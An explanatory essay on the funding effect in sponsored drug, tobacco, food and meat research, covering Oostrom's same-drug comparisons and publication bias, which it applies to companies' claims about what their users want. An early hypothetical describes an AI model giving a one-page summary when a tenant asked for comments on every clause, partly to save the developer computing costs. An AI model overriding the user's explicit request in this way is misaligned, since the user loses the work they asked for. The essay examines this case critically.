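# The funding effect in sponsored research and what it implies for companies' claims about what their users want

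## What the funding effect is and why it bears on claims about users

The funding effect is the association between who pays for a study and whether its results or conclusions favour the payer. The name comes from Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of environmental policy and planning at Tufts University, and researchers have found the effect in studies of drugs, tobacco, chemicals and food. Most of that work concerns company-funded studies of the company's own products. But companies also study their users. A firm that runs a music app or an AI assistant records what its users do, draws conclusions about what they want, and builds the product to match. It is an open question whether the causes of the funding effect also operate in this kind of research.

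Suppose a tenant gives an AI assistant a forty-page lease and asks for a comment on every clause, in order. The assistant instead returns a single page on the five riskiest clauses. It is working as intended, because the developer trained it with the help of a model of its users, which predicts that people who ask for everything are happier with the short version. Short answers also take less computing, so the developer saves a good deal of money over millions of requests.

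The developer may be right about the tenant. Many people ask for more than they will read, and it can be proper to decline a request. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on designing assistants that put the user's interest first, compares such cases with a doctor who refuses what a patient asks for and leaves the patient frustrated for a while. Few people would want that doctor to give in, but they might have more questions if the clinic saved money on every refusal. The tenant has the same reason to ask what evidence the developer has and who produced it.

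Suppose a developer's evidence about what its users want consists of past conversations with users' ratings, plus an experiment in which some users got long answers and others got short ones. The developer's own staff gathered the ratings, ran the experiment and decided which result would count as success. Users can't inspect any of it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues more generally that users cannot verify for themselves that an assistant operates in their interest, because they have no access to the developer's training data or evaluation procedures.

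### Association, bias and fraud

Krimsky's *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) traces the concept of the funding effect to the mid-1980s, when social scientists began to compare company-funded drug studies with related studies funded by governments or non-profit organisations. In his earlier article *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (2010), he asks whether the funding source can explain different outcomes among similar studies. One of his examples is a 1997 comparison by Turner and Spilich, in which scientists who acknowledged tobacco industry support typically reported that nicotine or smoking improved cognitive performance, while those who acknowledged none were almost evenly split in their conclusions.

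The funding effect is a pattern across groups of studies. In the news report *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, Krimsky explains that the effect holds "on a population scale". A reader who learns that a company paid for a particular trial has reason to read it more closely, but cannot conclude from the payment alone that the trial is wrong.

Turner and Spilich found an association, but bias is a stronger charge. Lisa Bero, who studies research integrity at the University of Colorado, defined bias at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) as a systematic error, or deviation from the truth, in a study's results. Calling the tobacco-funded findings biased therefore requires reason to think that they err in the funder's favor, not just that the funder liked them. Fraud also requires someone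 to publish a report knowing it is false. A researcher who in good faith picks a measure that favors the funder introduces bias but does not commit fraud.

An association can also arise without bias in any single study. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle writes in Food Politics' *Meat industry* (2026) that food companies are unlikely to sponsor research that might find their products harmful. If they fund only questions they expect to have favorable answers, every study they fund could be accurate and the literature as a whole would still favor their products. Krimsky therefore treats the funding effect as a symptom with several possible causes, and he warns social scientists against taking bias as the default explanation. Bero is readier to use the term "funding bias", though she grants that one cannot tell from counts of this kind how it arises.

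### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as profit, could distort a judgement meant to serve another purpose, such as a patient's health or the truth of a research finding. The standard account in medicine is *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report. On that account, the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone, so saying that a researcher has one judges their situation rather than them personally. If money does distort the judgement, that is a separate offence, perhaps misconduct or malpractice, and it calls for different procedures.

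The report's committee drew the line there because outsiders can rarely establish motives. A trial involves many small decisions, and even a full review of them would probably not show why the investigator made each one. People who rely on the result need a way to judge the circumstances without knowing the investigator's motives.

All researchers have interests, including ambition, loyalty to a theory and a wish to be proved right. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, offer rules of thumb for distinguishing these from conflicts. One is that a conflict can in principle be removed. An investigator can sell shares, for example, but can't undo their training in biochemistry. Another is that a conflict biases research in a consistent direction. A scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a dispute, whereas a sponsor's funding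 consistently pushes results in the sponsor's favour. This second rule helps explain why a funding effect could show up in the statistics, since errors in different directions tend to cancel out across a literature, while errors that all favour the sponsor add up.

Some conflicts of interest are more serious than others. To judge how likely undue influence is, the National Academies look at the value of the stake, the length and closeness of the relationship, and "the extent of discretion", meaning how much latitude a person has in making important decisions. The lead investigator of a clinical trial has a lot of latitude, because he or she decides which patients are eligible, what counts as an outcome, whether to attribute a side effect to the drug, which statistical analysis to run and how to report the result. Independent monitors and standard methods reduce both that latitude and the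 risk of undue influence.

### Risk ratios and odds ratios

Studies of the funding effect usually report their results in one of two forms, and readers who confuse them can misjudge the size of an effect badly. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, supply the numbers for a worked example. They sorted 500 studies of meat and health by the authors' declared ties to the meat industry and by whether the conclusion favoured meat. Leaving out 99 studies whose ties were unclear, the counts are these:

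| | Favourable conclusion | Other conclusion | Share favourable | Odds of favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ties (78 studies) | 54 | 24 | 69% | 2.25 to 1 |
| No industry ties (323 studies) | 28 | 295 | 9% | 0.095 to 1 |

The risk ratio divides one share by the other. Here it is about 8, meaning that a study with industry ties was about eight times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The odds ratio divides one set of odds by the other and comes to about 24. Both figures correctly describe the same table, but only the risk ratio can be read as "times as likely".

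The risk ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal for rare events. If something happens in 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02. The two diverge when the event is common, as favourable conclusions are among industry-tied studies. Researchers still report odds ratios because logistic regression, a common method of adjusting for other differences between the groups, produces them directly.

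Teimouri and colleagues adjusted for study design and for a score of methodological quality, and obtained an odds ratio of 16.4, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.5 to 35.8. They describe industry-tied studies as "16 times more likely" to favour meat, and Food Politics repeats the phrase. That cannot be right as a statement about likelihood, because 16 times the baseline of 9 per cent is well over 100 per cent. The association in this one field is strong on either measure, but a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for a risk ratio will think it at least twice as strong as it is.

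### Three kinds of preference

Preference inference means concluding what people want from their behaviour, their ratings or their answers. Companies that run online services rely heavily on behaviour. According to *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), platforms look at what users do to understand what they want. Economists call this the assumption of revealed preference. A behaviour-based preference is one inferred under this assumption. For example, if a tenant stops reading after a page, the inference is that the tenant wanted a page.

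A stated preference is what people say they want when asked, such as the tenant's request for every clause. Surveys collect stated preferences. In one survey, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents objected to AI that pushes a position or tries to influence its users, and some wrote that it should "leave the decision to the human". A considered preference is what a person would want on reflection and with the relevant information. For the tenant, that information might be what clause 31 would cost on moving out.

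What users do, what they say they want and what they would choose on reflection can all differ. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a user who puts on music to work to. Calm music serves her best, but when a distracting favourite comes on, she lets the autoplay run much longer, and the platform earns more as a result. Suppose we add a survey to this example. The app asks what she would like to hear more of, and she ticks "new artists" because she sees herself as that sort of listener. Her behaviour suggests that she wants her favourites, and her answer suggests that she wants new artists. If she reflected on how little she got done yesterday, she would choose the calm music.

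She can try to correct the platform's picture of her by changing what she does, but this is hard. In the paper's model, the platform gains in proportion to how long she listens, so she has to turn down her favourites often enough that offering calm music leads to more listening on average. Suppose a calm session lasts four songs on average and a session of favourites lasts ten. If she always accepts the calm music, she must accept the favourites less than 40 per cent of the time, despite her impulse in the moment to accept them.

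Asking people more often does not remove the difficulty. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) calls it problematic to equate engagement with users' true needs, and adds that how people are asked greatly influences what they say they want. Considered preferences leave no record, so somebody has to use judgement to estimate them from clicks and answers.

Companies gather much of their behavioural evidence through A/B tests, experiments that give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare what they do. In the lease example, the developer might send full reviews to half of such users and one-page summaries to the other half, then count approving ratings, follow-up questions and return visits. Because chance decides who gets which version, a large difference in the counts almost certainly comes from the version. In that respect an A/B test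 is better evidence than the table of meat studies, whose sponsors were not randomly assigned. But the test shows only what the versions made people do. If the users with short summaries ask fewer follow-up questions, they may have had all they needed, or they may have given up. Randomisation does not show which explanation is right, and the developer has a financial reason to prefer the first, because it would justify sending the cheaper summaries.

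### The comparison

A financial stake combined with freedom of judgement seems to bias sponsored research in the sponsor's favour, usually without fraud. A company that studies its own users has both, so its conclusions about what those users want may be biased towards what suits the company.

A conflict of interest requires a primary interest, which is a purpose that the judgement is supposed to serve. Medical researchers accept such a purpose when they take up their role, but a company selling a product has not obviously done so. Lange argues that developers of AI assistants have, because they build a system for advice or support that presents itself as acting for the user, and so invite the user to rely on it. On his view, a developer can have a conflict of loyalty whenever figures for engagement, retention or satisfaction influence how it optimises the assistant, even if no user is harmed.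 Others may reject such a broad duty, but the comparison with medical research needs only a narrower one. A developer that justifies a decision by saying "this is what users want" is making a claim about users. Its judgement should then serve the accuracy of that claim, and profit can distort that judgement.

The comparison between drug trials and product experiments is a hypothesis. The two differ in many ways, and some of the differences could weaken it. For example, a company that misreads its customers can lose them. A company's stake in a claim also doesn't make the claim false. If tenants who had seen both versions of the lease review kept choosing the single page, the developer's finding would still hold, however much the developer saved on computing. Even if companies' findings tended to suit them, that would prove little on its own, because giving people what they want is often profitable.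 Social scientists detected the funding effect by comparing company-funded studies with similar studies funded by others. Studies funded by others are harder to assemble for claims about users, because the company holds the records.

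## How large the funding effect is and whether it is bias

People other than the manufacturers have run plenty of studies on drugs, tobacco and food, so researchers can compare how often sponsored and unsponsored studies favour the manufacturers' side. Sponsored studies usually do so more often, but the gap varies a great deal between fields, and part of it may have causes other than distorted research.

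### Drugs and medical devices

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews the evidence on medical treatments. It covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies with studies that others paid for. Pooled data from the 25 papers with usable data on efficacy showed that sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if half of the independent studies in some area report favourable results for a drug, one would expect about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones to do so. Across 29 papers, sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

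The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show whether funding had an effect.

They also looked for signs that companies run worse trials, and mostly didn't find them. Sponsored and independent studies did about equally well at randomising patients, hiding the next patient's assignment from the investigator, keeping patients in the trial, and avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and investigators from knowing who gets which treatment. The usual checks for careless trials therefore don't explain why sponsored studies get more favourable results.

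Cochrane's reviewers found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers). Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues had found something similar in *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003). Of the trials with for-profit funding, 51 per cent recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice. The adjusted odds ratio against non-profit funding was 5.3, which at that rate of recommendation means roughly three times as often. Neither the size of the treatment effect nor the side effects seemed to account for the difference, so company-funded authors were apparently readier to recommend a drug on similar evidence.

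The funding effect is also strong in trials that compare one active drug with another. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* reports an odds ratio of 2.8 for favourable findings under industry funding. Some of these trials test only whether a drug is about as good as its rival, or at least not much worse. Of the 57 such trials that industry funded, 55 produced the result the sponsor wanted. This could be because the trials were rigged, or equally because companies fund this kind of trial only when they are fairly sure of the result.

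A modest funding effect matters more when companies pay for most of the important evidence. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* summarises a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, of which 68 per cent had industry funding. The industry-funded trials typically favoured the sponsor, though the researchers say this does not necessarily prove bias.

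### Tobacco and food

The gap is far wider in tobacco research. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors graded the articles' quality without knowing who had written them or what the study's hypotheses were. Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with tobacco industry ties had written 29 of those. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, industry affiliation was the only factor associated with that conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

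The risk ratio must be far smaller. Authors without tobacco ties wrote at most 77 of the 106 reviews, including the other 10 "not harmful" ones, so at least 13 per cent of their reviews found no harm. Even if every review by affiliated authors found no harm, the unadjusted risk ratio would be at most about 7.7.

That is still a huge difference, and it is harder to explain away than most of the drug findings. A drug company may sponsor trials of its drug because the drug is good, but reviewers of passive smoking were judging the same exposure, largely from the same published research, and the conclusion that tobacco-affiliated authors favoured was false. The figures show that this set of reviews erred in the funder's favour. They don't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out people who already believed that conclusion.

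The most striking recent figures on food come from Teimouri and colleagues' analysis of 500 studies on meat. Of the independent studies, 9 per cent favoured meat. Applying the adjusted odds ratio of 16.4 to that share gives about 61 per cent for studies with industry ties, which would make them roughly seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. This is an approximation, because the adjusted analysis used 391 of the 500 studies.

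Press accounts of the study disagree about the percentages. DeSmog's *Industry-Linked Studies Disproportionately Advocate Meat Consumption* gives 69 per cent against 9, while Faunalytics' *Meat Industry Influence On Nutrition Research* gives 75 against 10. Both pairs are in the paper. They refer to different kinds of tie:

| Tie to the meat industry | Favourable, with the tie | Favourable, without it |
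|---|---|---|
| Funding | 47 of 63 (75%) | 38 of 367 (10%) |
| Author affiliation | 16 of 16 (100%) | 79 of 460 (17%) |
| Declared conflict of interest | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 67 of 425 (16%) |
| Any of these | 54 of 78 (69%) | 28 of 323 (9%) |

The bottom row is the best one to quote because only its comparison group excludes industry-funded studies. The 460 studies without an industry author, for example, include many that the industry funded, which raises their favourable share to 17 per cent.

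The reviewers classified each conclusion before they knew about the study's industry ties, so their suspicions had little chance to affect the count. They were also right to adjust for quality and design, because industry-tied studies scored lower on average (61 per cent against 80) and included more experiments, which tended to score badly whoever funded them.

The adjustment can't correct for differences in the questions the studies address. Teimouri told DeSmog that meat benefits some people, such as the undernourished, so it is quite easy to design a study whose answer one knows in advance. A study of iron intake in malnourished children and a study of bowel cancer in middle-aged Americans could both be correct, so part of the gap may reflect which questions the industry chooses to fund.

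Other figures for food are hard to compare with these. Teimouri and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis by Lesser and colleagues in which 63 per cent of industry-tied studies of drinks reached favourable conclusions, and a later analysis of reviews on sugary drinks and weight in which the share was 83 per cent. Neither number measures a funding effect unless we also know how often independent studies reached the same conclusions. Some estimates of the effect are small. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites work by Rao in which industry-funded nutrition studies had 3.2 per cent more positive findings than others, and research on grains accounted for most of the difference.

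Counting favourable conclusions is a crude measure, since authors can draw a favourable conclusion from an unimpressive result. At the National Academies workshop, Bero described a study of dairy foods and cardiovascular disease that compared the results themselves. The combined independent studies showed almost no effect, while the industry-sponsored ones showed a larger effect in dairy's favour. She cautioned that such differences are hard to detect, because many other things also influence the size of an effect.

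### The same two drugs under different sponsors

Two other explanations for the funding effect are innocent, or at least less serious than bias. A company may put its money into products that really are better. Or it may test its products against weak competitors, so that each trial reports its comparison accurately but the comparison favors the product. Either practice would look the same as bias in a simple count of favorable results.

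Different parties often test the same pair of drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares these trials to control for the quality of the sponsor's drug and the weakness of its competitor. If Effexor beats Prozac when Effexor's maker pays for the trial and loses when someone else pays, neither factor can explain the switch, because the drugs are the same in both cases.

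This is roughly what happened with the antidepressant Effexor. Wyeth introduced it in 1993 and then funded trials against Prozac, Eli Lilly's bestseller. Effexor was more effective in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in 1 of the 3 trials with other funding. The example illustrates the method but is weak evidence, because with only three trials in the second group, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided in Wyeth's favour about one time in eight.

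So Oostrom repeated the comparison for as many drugs as she could. She started from two large collections of double-blind trials, one covering 21 antidepressants and the other 14 antipsychotics. Her main analysis uses 509 published trials with 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients who get the same treatment). She counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer had funded the trial, if an author worked for the company, or if the company was mentioned in certain other places, such as the authors' declarations of interest.

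Her figures for the antidepressant paroxetine show how the calculation works. The percentages are the patients whose depression scores fell by at least half:

| | Paroxetine | Placebo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine's maker involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Maker not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Subtracting one gap from the other gives a sponsorship effect of 14 percentage points. Placebo patients also did better in the sponsored trials, perhaps because those trials enrolled people who were more likely to recover anyway. Comparing the gaps, rather than the raw response to paroxetine, removes any effect that raised the response equally in the paroxetine and placebo groups.

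To combine many such comparisons, Oostrom estimates a regression:

*y*ᵢⱼ = α + β·Sponsorᵢⱼ + *X*ᵢⱼγ + *G* + εᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the efficacy of the drug in arm *i* of trial *j*, usually measured relative to the placebo or, if there was none, to the least effective drug in the comparison. Sponsorᵢⱼ is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if it wasn't. *X* stands for the year of publication and the rating scale. The important term, *G*, gives each drug a separate baseline for each alternative it is compared with, so paroxetine has one baseline against placebo and another against Effexor. The estimate of β therefore uses only cases where the same drug was compared with the same alternative under different sponsorship.

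She estimates that β, the effect of the manufacturer's involvement, is 0.17 standard deviations. The average arm had a relative efficacy of 0.35, so that involvement made a drug look about 50 per cent more effective. Sponsored arms were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, against an average of 24 per cent, and 28 points more likely to be the best treatment in the trial.

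Oostrom finds that both innocent explanations are partly true. Companies do test more effective drugs and compare them with worse ones, so earlier counts of the funding effect included the influence of these choices. But a substantial effect remains after she accounts for them.

Part of the funding effect could come from the timing of trials. Companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, and a drug may win approval partly because its early trials overstated its benefits by chance. Later trials would then look worse whoever paid for them. When Oostrom adjusts for the time since approval, the effect falls from 0.17 to 0.14, and it stays at about that level when she drops every trial from before approval. Chance results in early trials may therefore account for some of the effect, but probably not most of it. The estimate is 0.16 when the regression includes all the recorded characteristics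 of trials and patients, so dosage, length of trial, severity of illness, and patients' age and sex account for very little of the effect.

The comparison between companies is perhaps the most telling. Oostrom finds an effect of 0.25 for pairs of drugs whose trials were all industry-funded, compared with 0.16 for pairs that also had unsponsored trials. In these trials, each firm's drug looked better when that firm was involved. One would not expect this if commercial trials simply tended to be better run, or better at bringing out any drug's benefits.

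The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate drops to 0.10 when larger trials count for more. The effect is clear for antidepressants, at about 0.22, but for antipsychotics the estimate is 0.09 and the true effect could be zero. All of the drugs are psychiatric, and doctors measure their benefits by rating patients on a scale. This leaves more room for judgement than a laboratory test, so the effect might be smaller for other kinds of drug.

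### Trials that nobody saw

Oostrom attributes most of the effect to publication bias, the greater chance that favourable results are published. She had the results of 77 unpublished trials, so she could compare them with the published ones. An extra standard deviation of relative efficacy was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication among sponsored arms and a 3-point higher chance among unsponsored arms, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Unfavourable results for a drug therefore seem to have reduced a trial's chance of publication mainly when the drug's manufacturer was involved.

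It is much harder to establish how much of the 0.17 this explains, because outsiders cannot see most unpublished trials. Oostrom approaches the problem using the public registry in which researchers record trials before running them. From 2006 to 2010 the registry lists 163 antidepressant trials that fit her criteria, and her data contain results for only 23 per cent of them.

Oostrom then fills in the missing trials with copies of the unpublished ones she has. Adding each of those once cuts the sponsorship effect by 20 per cent. Assuming that each represents four trials that were run cuts it by about half. If every trial in the data, published or not, represents four, and all the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, the cut is about 90 per cent. That last estimate counts each unpublished trial 19 times, so it relies heavily on 77 trials found through regulators, company websites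 and similar sources. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise and reports large standard errors. It seems safe to say that publication bias explains a good deal of the sponsorship effect, and a reasonable guess is that it explains most of it.

The trial design features she could observe explain about 4 per cent of the effect. But the confidence interval runs from minus 38 to plus 45 per cent, so they could still account for nearly half of it. She also had no data on things like how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the drug.

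### How much sponsored trials exaggerate

Oostrom covers one branch of medicine. Researchers elsewhere apply the same idea more loosely by comparing trials within a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of trials on one question. These trials at least study the same treatment and outcome, even if they don't match as closely as two trials of Effexor against Prozac.

These studies report their findings as a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose the odds of a relapse on a drug are 0.60 times the odds on placebo in independent trials, and 0.54 times in company-funded trials. The ratio is then 0.54 divided by 0.60, or 0.90. A ratio below 1 means the company-funded trials show a larger benefit.

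On this measure the evidence is weak. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found a ratio of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with no exaggeration. They also split the studies into two groups, as they had planned in advance. In studies that classified trials only by whether a company had paid, the ratio was 1.06, the opposite of exaggeration. In studies that classified them by whether the funder could influence the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), which the researchers describe as an exaggeration of 12 per cent. The difference is plausible, since a company that only pays for a trial has fewer ways to affect the result than one that designs it and analyses the data. But it rests on eight studies, and the researchers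 say it needs confirmation.

COMFIT, a consortium that shares data for this purpose, should provide confirmation. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe its database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials. Their preliminary ratio is 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), which points to a small but real exaggeration. However, it comes from a single study that supplied about a fifth of the data, and they stress that it is not their primary analysis, which the consortium does not appear to have published yet. The database is also limited because 35 per cent of its trials do not report who funded them.

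An exaggeration of around a tenth can be consistent with Cochrane's finding that sponsored studies have favourable results 1.27 times as often. When many trials are close to the threshold for a favourable result, a small exaggeration moves many of them over it. Suppose that each independent trial in the relapse example is just large enough to have an even chance of a statistically significant result. Moving the odds ratio from 0.60 to 0.54 makes the effect about a fifth larger on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for the test, which raises the chance of significance from 50 to about 66 per cent. Sponsored trials would then succeed about 1.3 times as often.

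Confusing how often sponsored trials produce favourable results with how much they exaggerate benefits can lead to bad corrections. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, recounts a suggestion by the philosopher Miriam Solomon to divide the results of company-funded trials by 2.05, an odds ratio she takes from the Cochrane review. A painkiller that seemed three times as likely as placebo to bring relief would then count as 1.46 times as likely. But 2.05 compares how often studies come out favourable, not how much any one study overstates a benefit. Estimates of that overstatement suggest a correction closer to a tenth than to a half.

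### Whether funding is itself a bias

Cochrane's reviewers judge each trial with a "risk of bias" tool, a list of known problems that they mark as low, unclear or high risk. In 2013 Bero and the statistician Jonathan Sterne disagreed about whether funding should be on the list. Bero argued that it should, because it fits the definition of bias and good evidence links it to skewed findings. In her view, leaving it out makes sense only if reviewers can identify and perfectly measure every way a funder affects a trial.

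In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, Sterne (2013) questioned whether reviewers should class industry-funded studies as being at high risk of bias, and pointed out that highly skilled and experienced professionals tend to run them. The objection has some force, because the tool already marks down a company's trial for faults such as bad blinding, and marking it down for its funding as well would penalise even a trial with no detectable fault.

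The 2017 Cochrane review, which Bero co-wrote, found that sponsored trials had more favourable results but did no worse on the standard checks for bias. This does not settle the matter, because the finding is consistent with both views. Either the checks miss something important, as Bero would expect, or the trials are sound and the results differ for other reasons, such as better drugs and weaker comparison treatments.

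Roig-Loscertales takes the second view further and wants to drop the notion of funding bias altogether. He draws two conditions from Cochrane's definition of bias as systematic error. To call a feature of a trial a source of bias, one must explain how it distorts the results and show empirically that it does. Letting investigators choose who gets the treatment meets both conditions, because they may pick patients who suit their expectations and there is solid evidence that trials without randomisation can give distorted results. He argues that industry funding meets neither. He adds that company trials follow the rules on registration and reporting at least as well as publicly funded ones do, and that it is unfair to treat them as inherently suspect because of who funded them.

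He also has a reasonable complaint about some of his opponents. The sociologist Sergio Sismondo, for example, thinks that companies influence research through many small actions, each of which may comply with the methodological rules. Roig-Loscertales calls this a "holist" view, in contrast to the "atomist" view that specific faults appear in some trials and not in others. The holist view could well be true, but it is hard to test, because if a flawless trial is what a skilful sponsor would produce, inspecting the trial could never count in the sponsor's favour.

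Oostrom answers a good part of this case by comparing results within the same pair of drugs. Sponsors' backing better drugs or picking weaker rivals cannot explain a difference that persists there. She also offers a mechanism, selective publication, and some direct evidence for it. Roig-Loscertales uses a case study to argue that one cannot simply assume that industry-funded studies get different results from others. That is a fair warning about any particular set of trials, but the funding effect is a claim about averages, and a single case is weak evidence against an average over hundreds of trials.

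Sterne may be right on a narrower point. If most of the effect comes from unfavourable trials that are never published, each published trial could be accurate, and it would be a mistake to mark any of them down for having a sponsor. The fault would lie in which trials get published. Medicine already calls this publication bias, so "funding bias" may not describe anything new. Sterne would then be right about how to score a single trial, and Bero would be right that a reader who relies on the published literature will be misled in the sponsors' favour.

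Still, we can't conclude that the trials themselves are sound. Nejstgaard's ratio of 0.88, where funders could influence the trial, may reflect distortion inside some of them, although missing trials could also produce that figure. A good part of Oostrom's effect might also come from features of the trials that she could not observe.

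## How findings come to favour a sponsor without fraud

In every study, someone chooses the question, what to compare the product with, what to measure, whether to publish, and how to word the conclusion. Each of these choices can favour the sponsor without anyone reporting a false number. This may be why sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do, even though they do about as well on the usual checks for careless work.

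### The question

A company whose product is under suspicion can pay for research on something else. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial distraction", and one of its examples is the tobacco industry's promotion of research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so a study that finds the link can be sound, but people who hear a lot about asbestos may worry less about cigarettes.

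The tobacco companies did this deliberately. In 1954 the heads of the largest US firms founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations company. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill had convinced them that it was better to support science than to shun it, and they used their funding to amplify sceptics of the link between smoking and disease. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), David Michaels, a professor of public health at George Washington University, said the industry did everything it could to point to other causes of lung cancer and sent doctors a newsletter with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men".

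The companies did much the same for second-hand smoke. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* recounts that in the 1990s Philip Morris cited studies linking children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cookers. The industry's Center for Indoor Air Research then funded asthma research that played down the harm from smoke. Many of the individual findings may well have been true, since damp and infections do make children cough.

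The sugar industry set up the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943 to fund research that supported its position. When the tobacco committee opened eleven years later, it hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. In 1965 the foundation secretly paid for a review of diet and heart disease, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1967. *In defense of sugar* concludes that the reviewers stressed how uncertain the evidence against sugar was and overstated the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat.

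The secrecy makes this a poor example of innocent influence, and people disagree about what the money achieved. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk*, a review highly critical of the sugar industry, acknowledges that some historians think the industry merely exploited a view that many academics already held. If they are right, the foundation only had to pay people to write what they already believed about fat.

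These histories show what the companies intended, but not how far they shifted research as a whole. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an attempt by Fabbri and colleagues to measure this. Of the food-industry projects they examined, 40 per cent concerned lack of physical activity and 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. We would expect this pattern if food companies prefer explanations for obesity other than processed food, but the figures would be more informative if compared with the same count for publicly funded projects. According to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, studies disagree about whether industry money skews academic research agendas, and many of them rely on asking researchers, who may not notice the influence.

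### The comparator

A drug trial measures how well a drug works compared with something else, and the sponsor often chooses the comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. None of these comparisons can show that a competitor's drug works better.

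Trials against a competitor's drug can also favour the sponsor, though they would seem harder to bias. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) examined the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials comparing newer schizophrenia drugs. They masked the drugs' names and doses, then had two doctors who didn't know the sponsors judge which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. The title describes the result, which can't be a consistent ranking, because if olanzapine beats risperidone and risperidone beats quetiapine, olanzapine should also beat quetiapine.

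Two members of the team then read the full reports to see how this could have happened. Risperidone was the clearest case. By the mid-1990s there was evidence that it worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement-related side effects with no extra benefit. Its maker ran trials at 2 to 6 mg, while competitors consistently used higher doses and allowed up to 12 mg in several trials. By contrast, trials of other drugs often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg.

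Doctors have to start risperidone at a low dose and raise it in steps, while patients on olanzapine can start at a full dose, so olanzapine has a head start in a trial of only a few weeks. Risperidone had also been on sale for years before some of its competitors, so patients who had not improved on it could end up in a trial that tested it again. Few reports stated whether the investigators had excluded such patients.

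A company could defend most of these choices. Trial planners often took the dose range from the manufacturer's own package insert, so a competitor that gave 10 mg of risperidone could say it was following the label. Heres and colleagues accept that most of the problems were subtle, and they don't think the sponsors set out to mislead. They also stress that they have no proof that any of these features changed a result. Proof would require repeating the same trial without the suspect feature. Oostrom's estimate of the sponsorship effect hardly changed when she adjusted for dosage and other recorded characteristics, so doses may matter less on average than the worst examples suggest.

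Some later evidence supports the concern about doses. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies and found that clozapine, another of these drugs, was superior to risperidone at doses above 400 mg a day. Heres and colleagues had noticed several trials with an average clozapine dose below 400 mg. Such a trial could report its results accurately and still miss clozapine's advantage. The pooled results also contradict the circular ranking in the title of Heres and colleagues' paper, because olanzapine did better than both risperidone and quetiapine.

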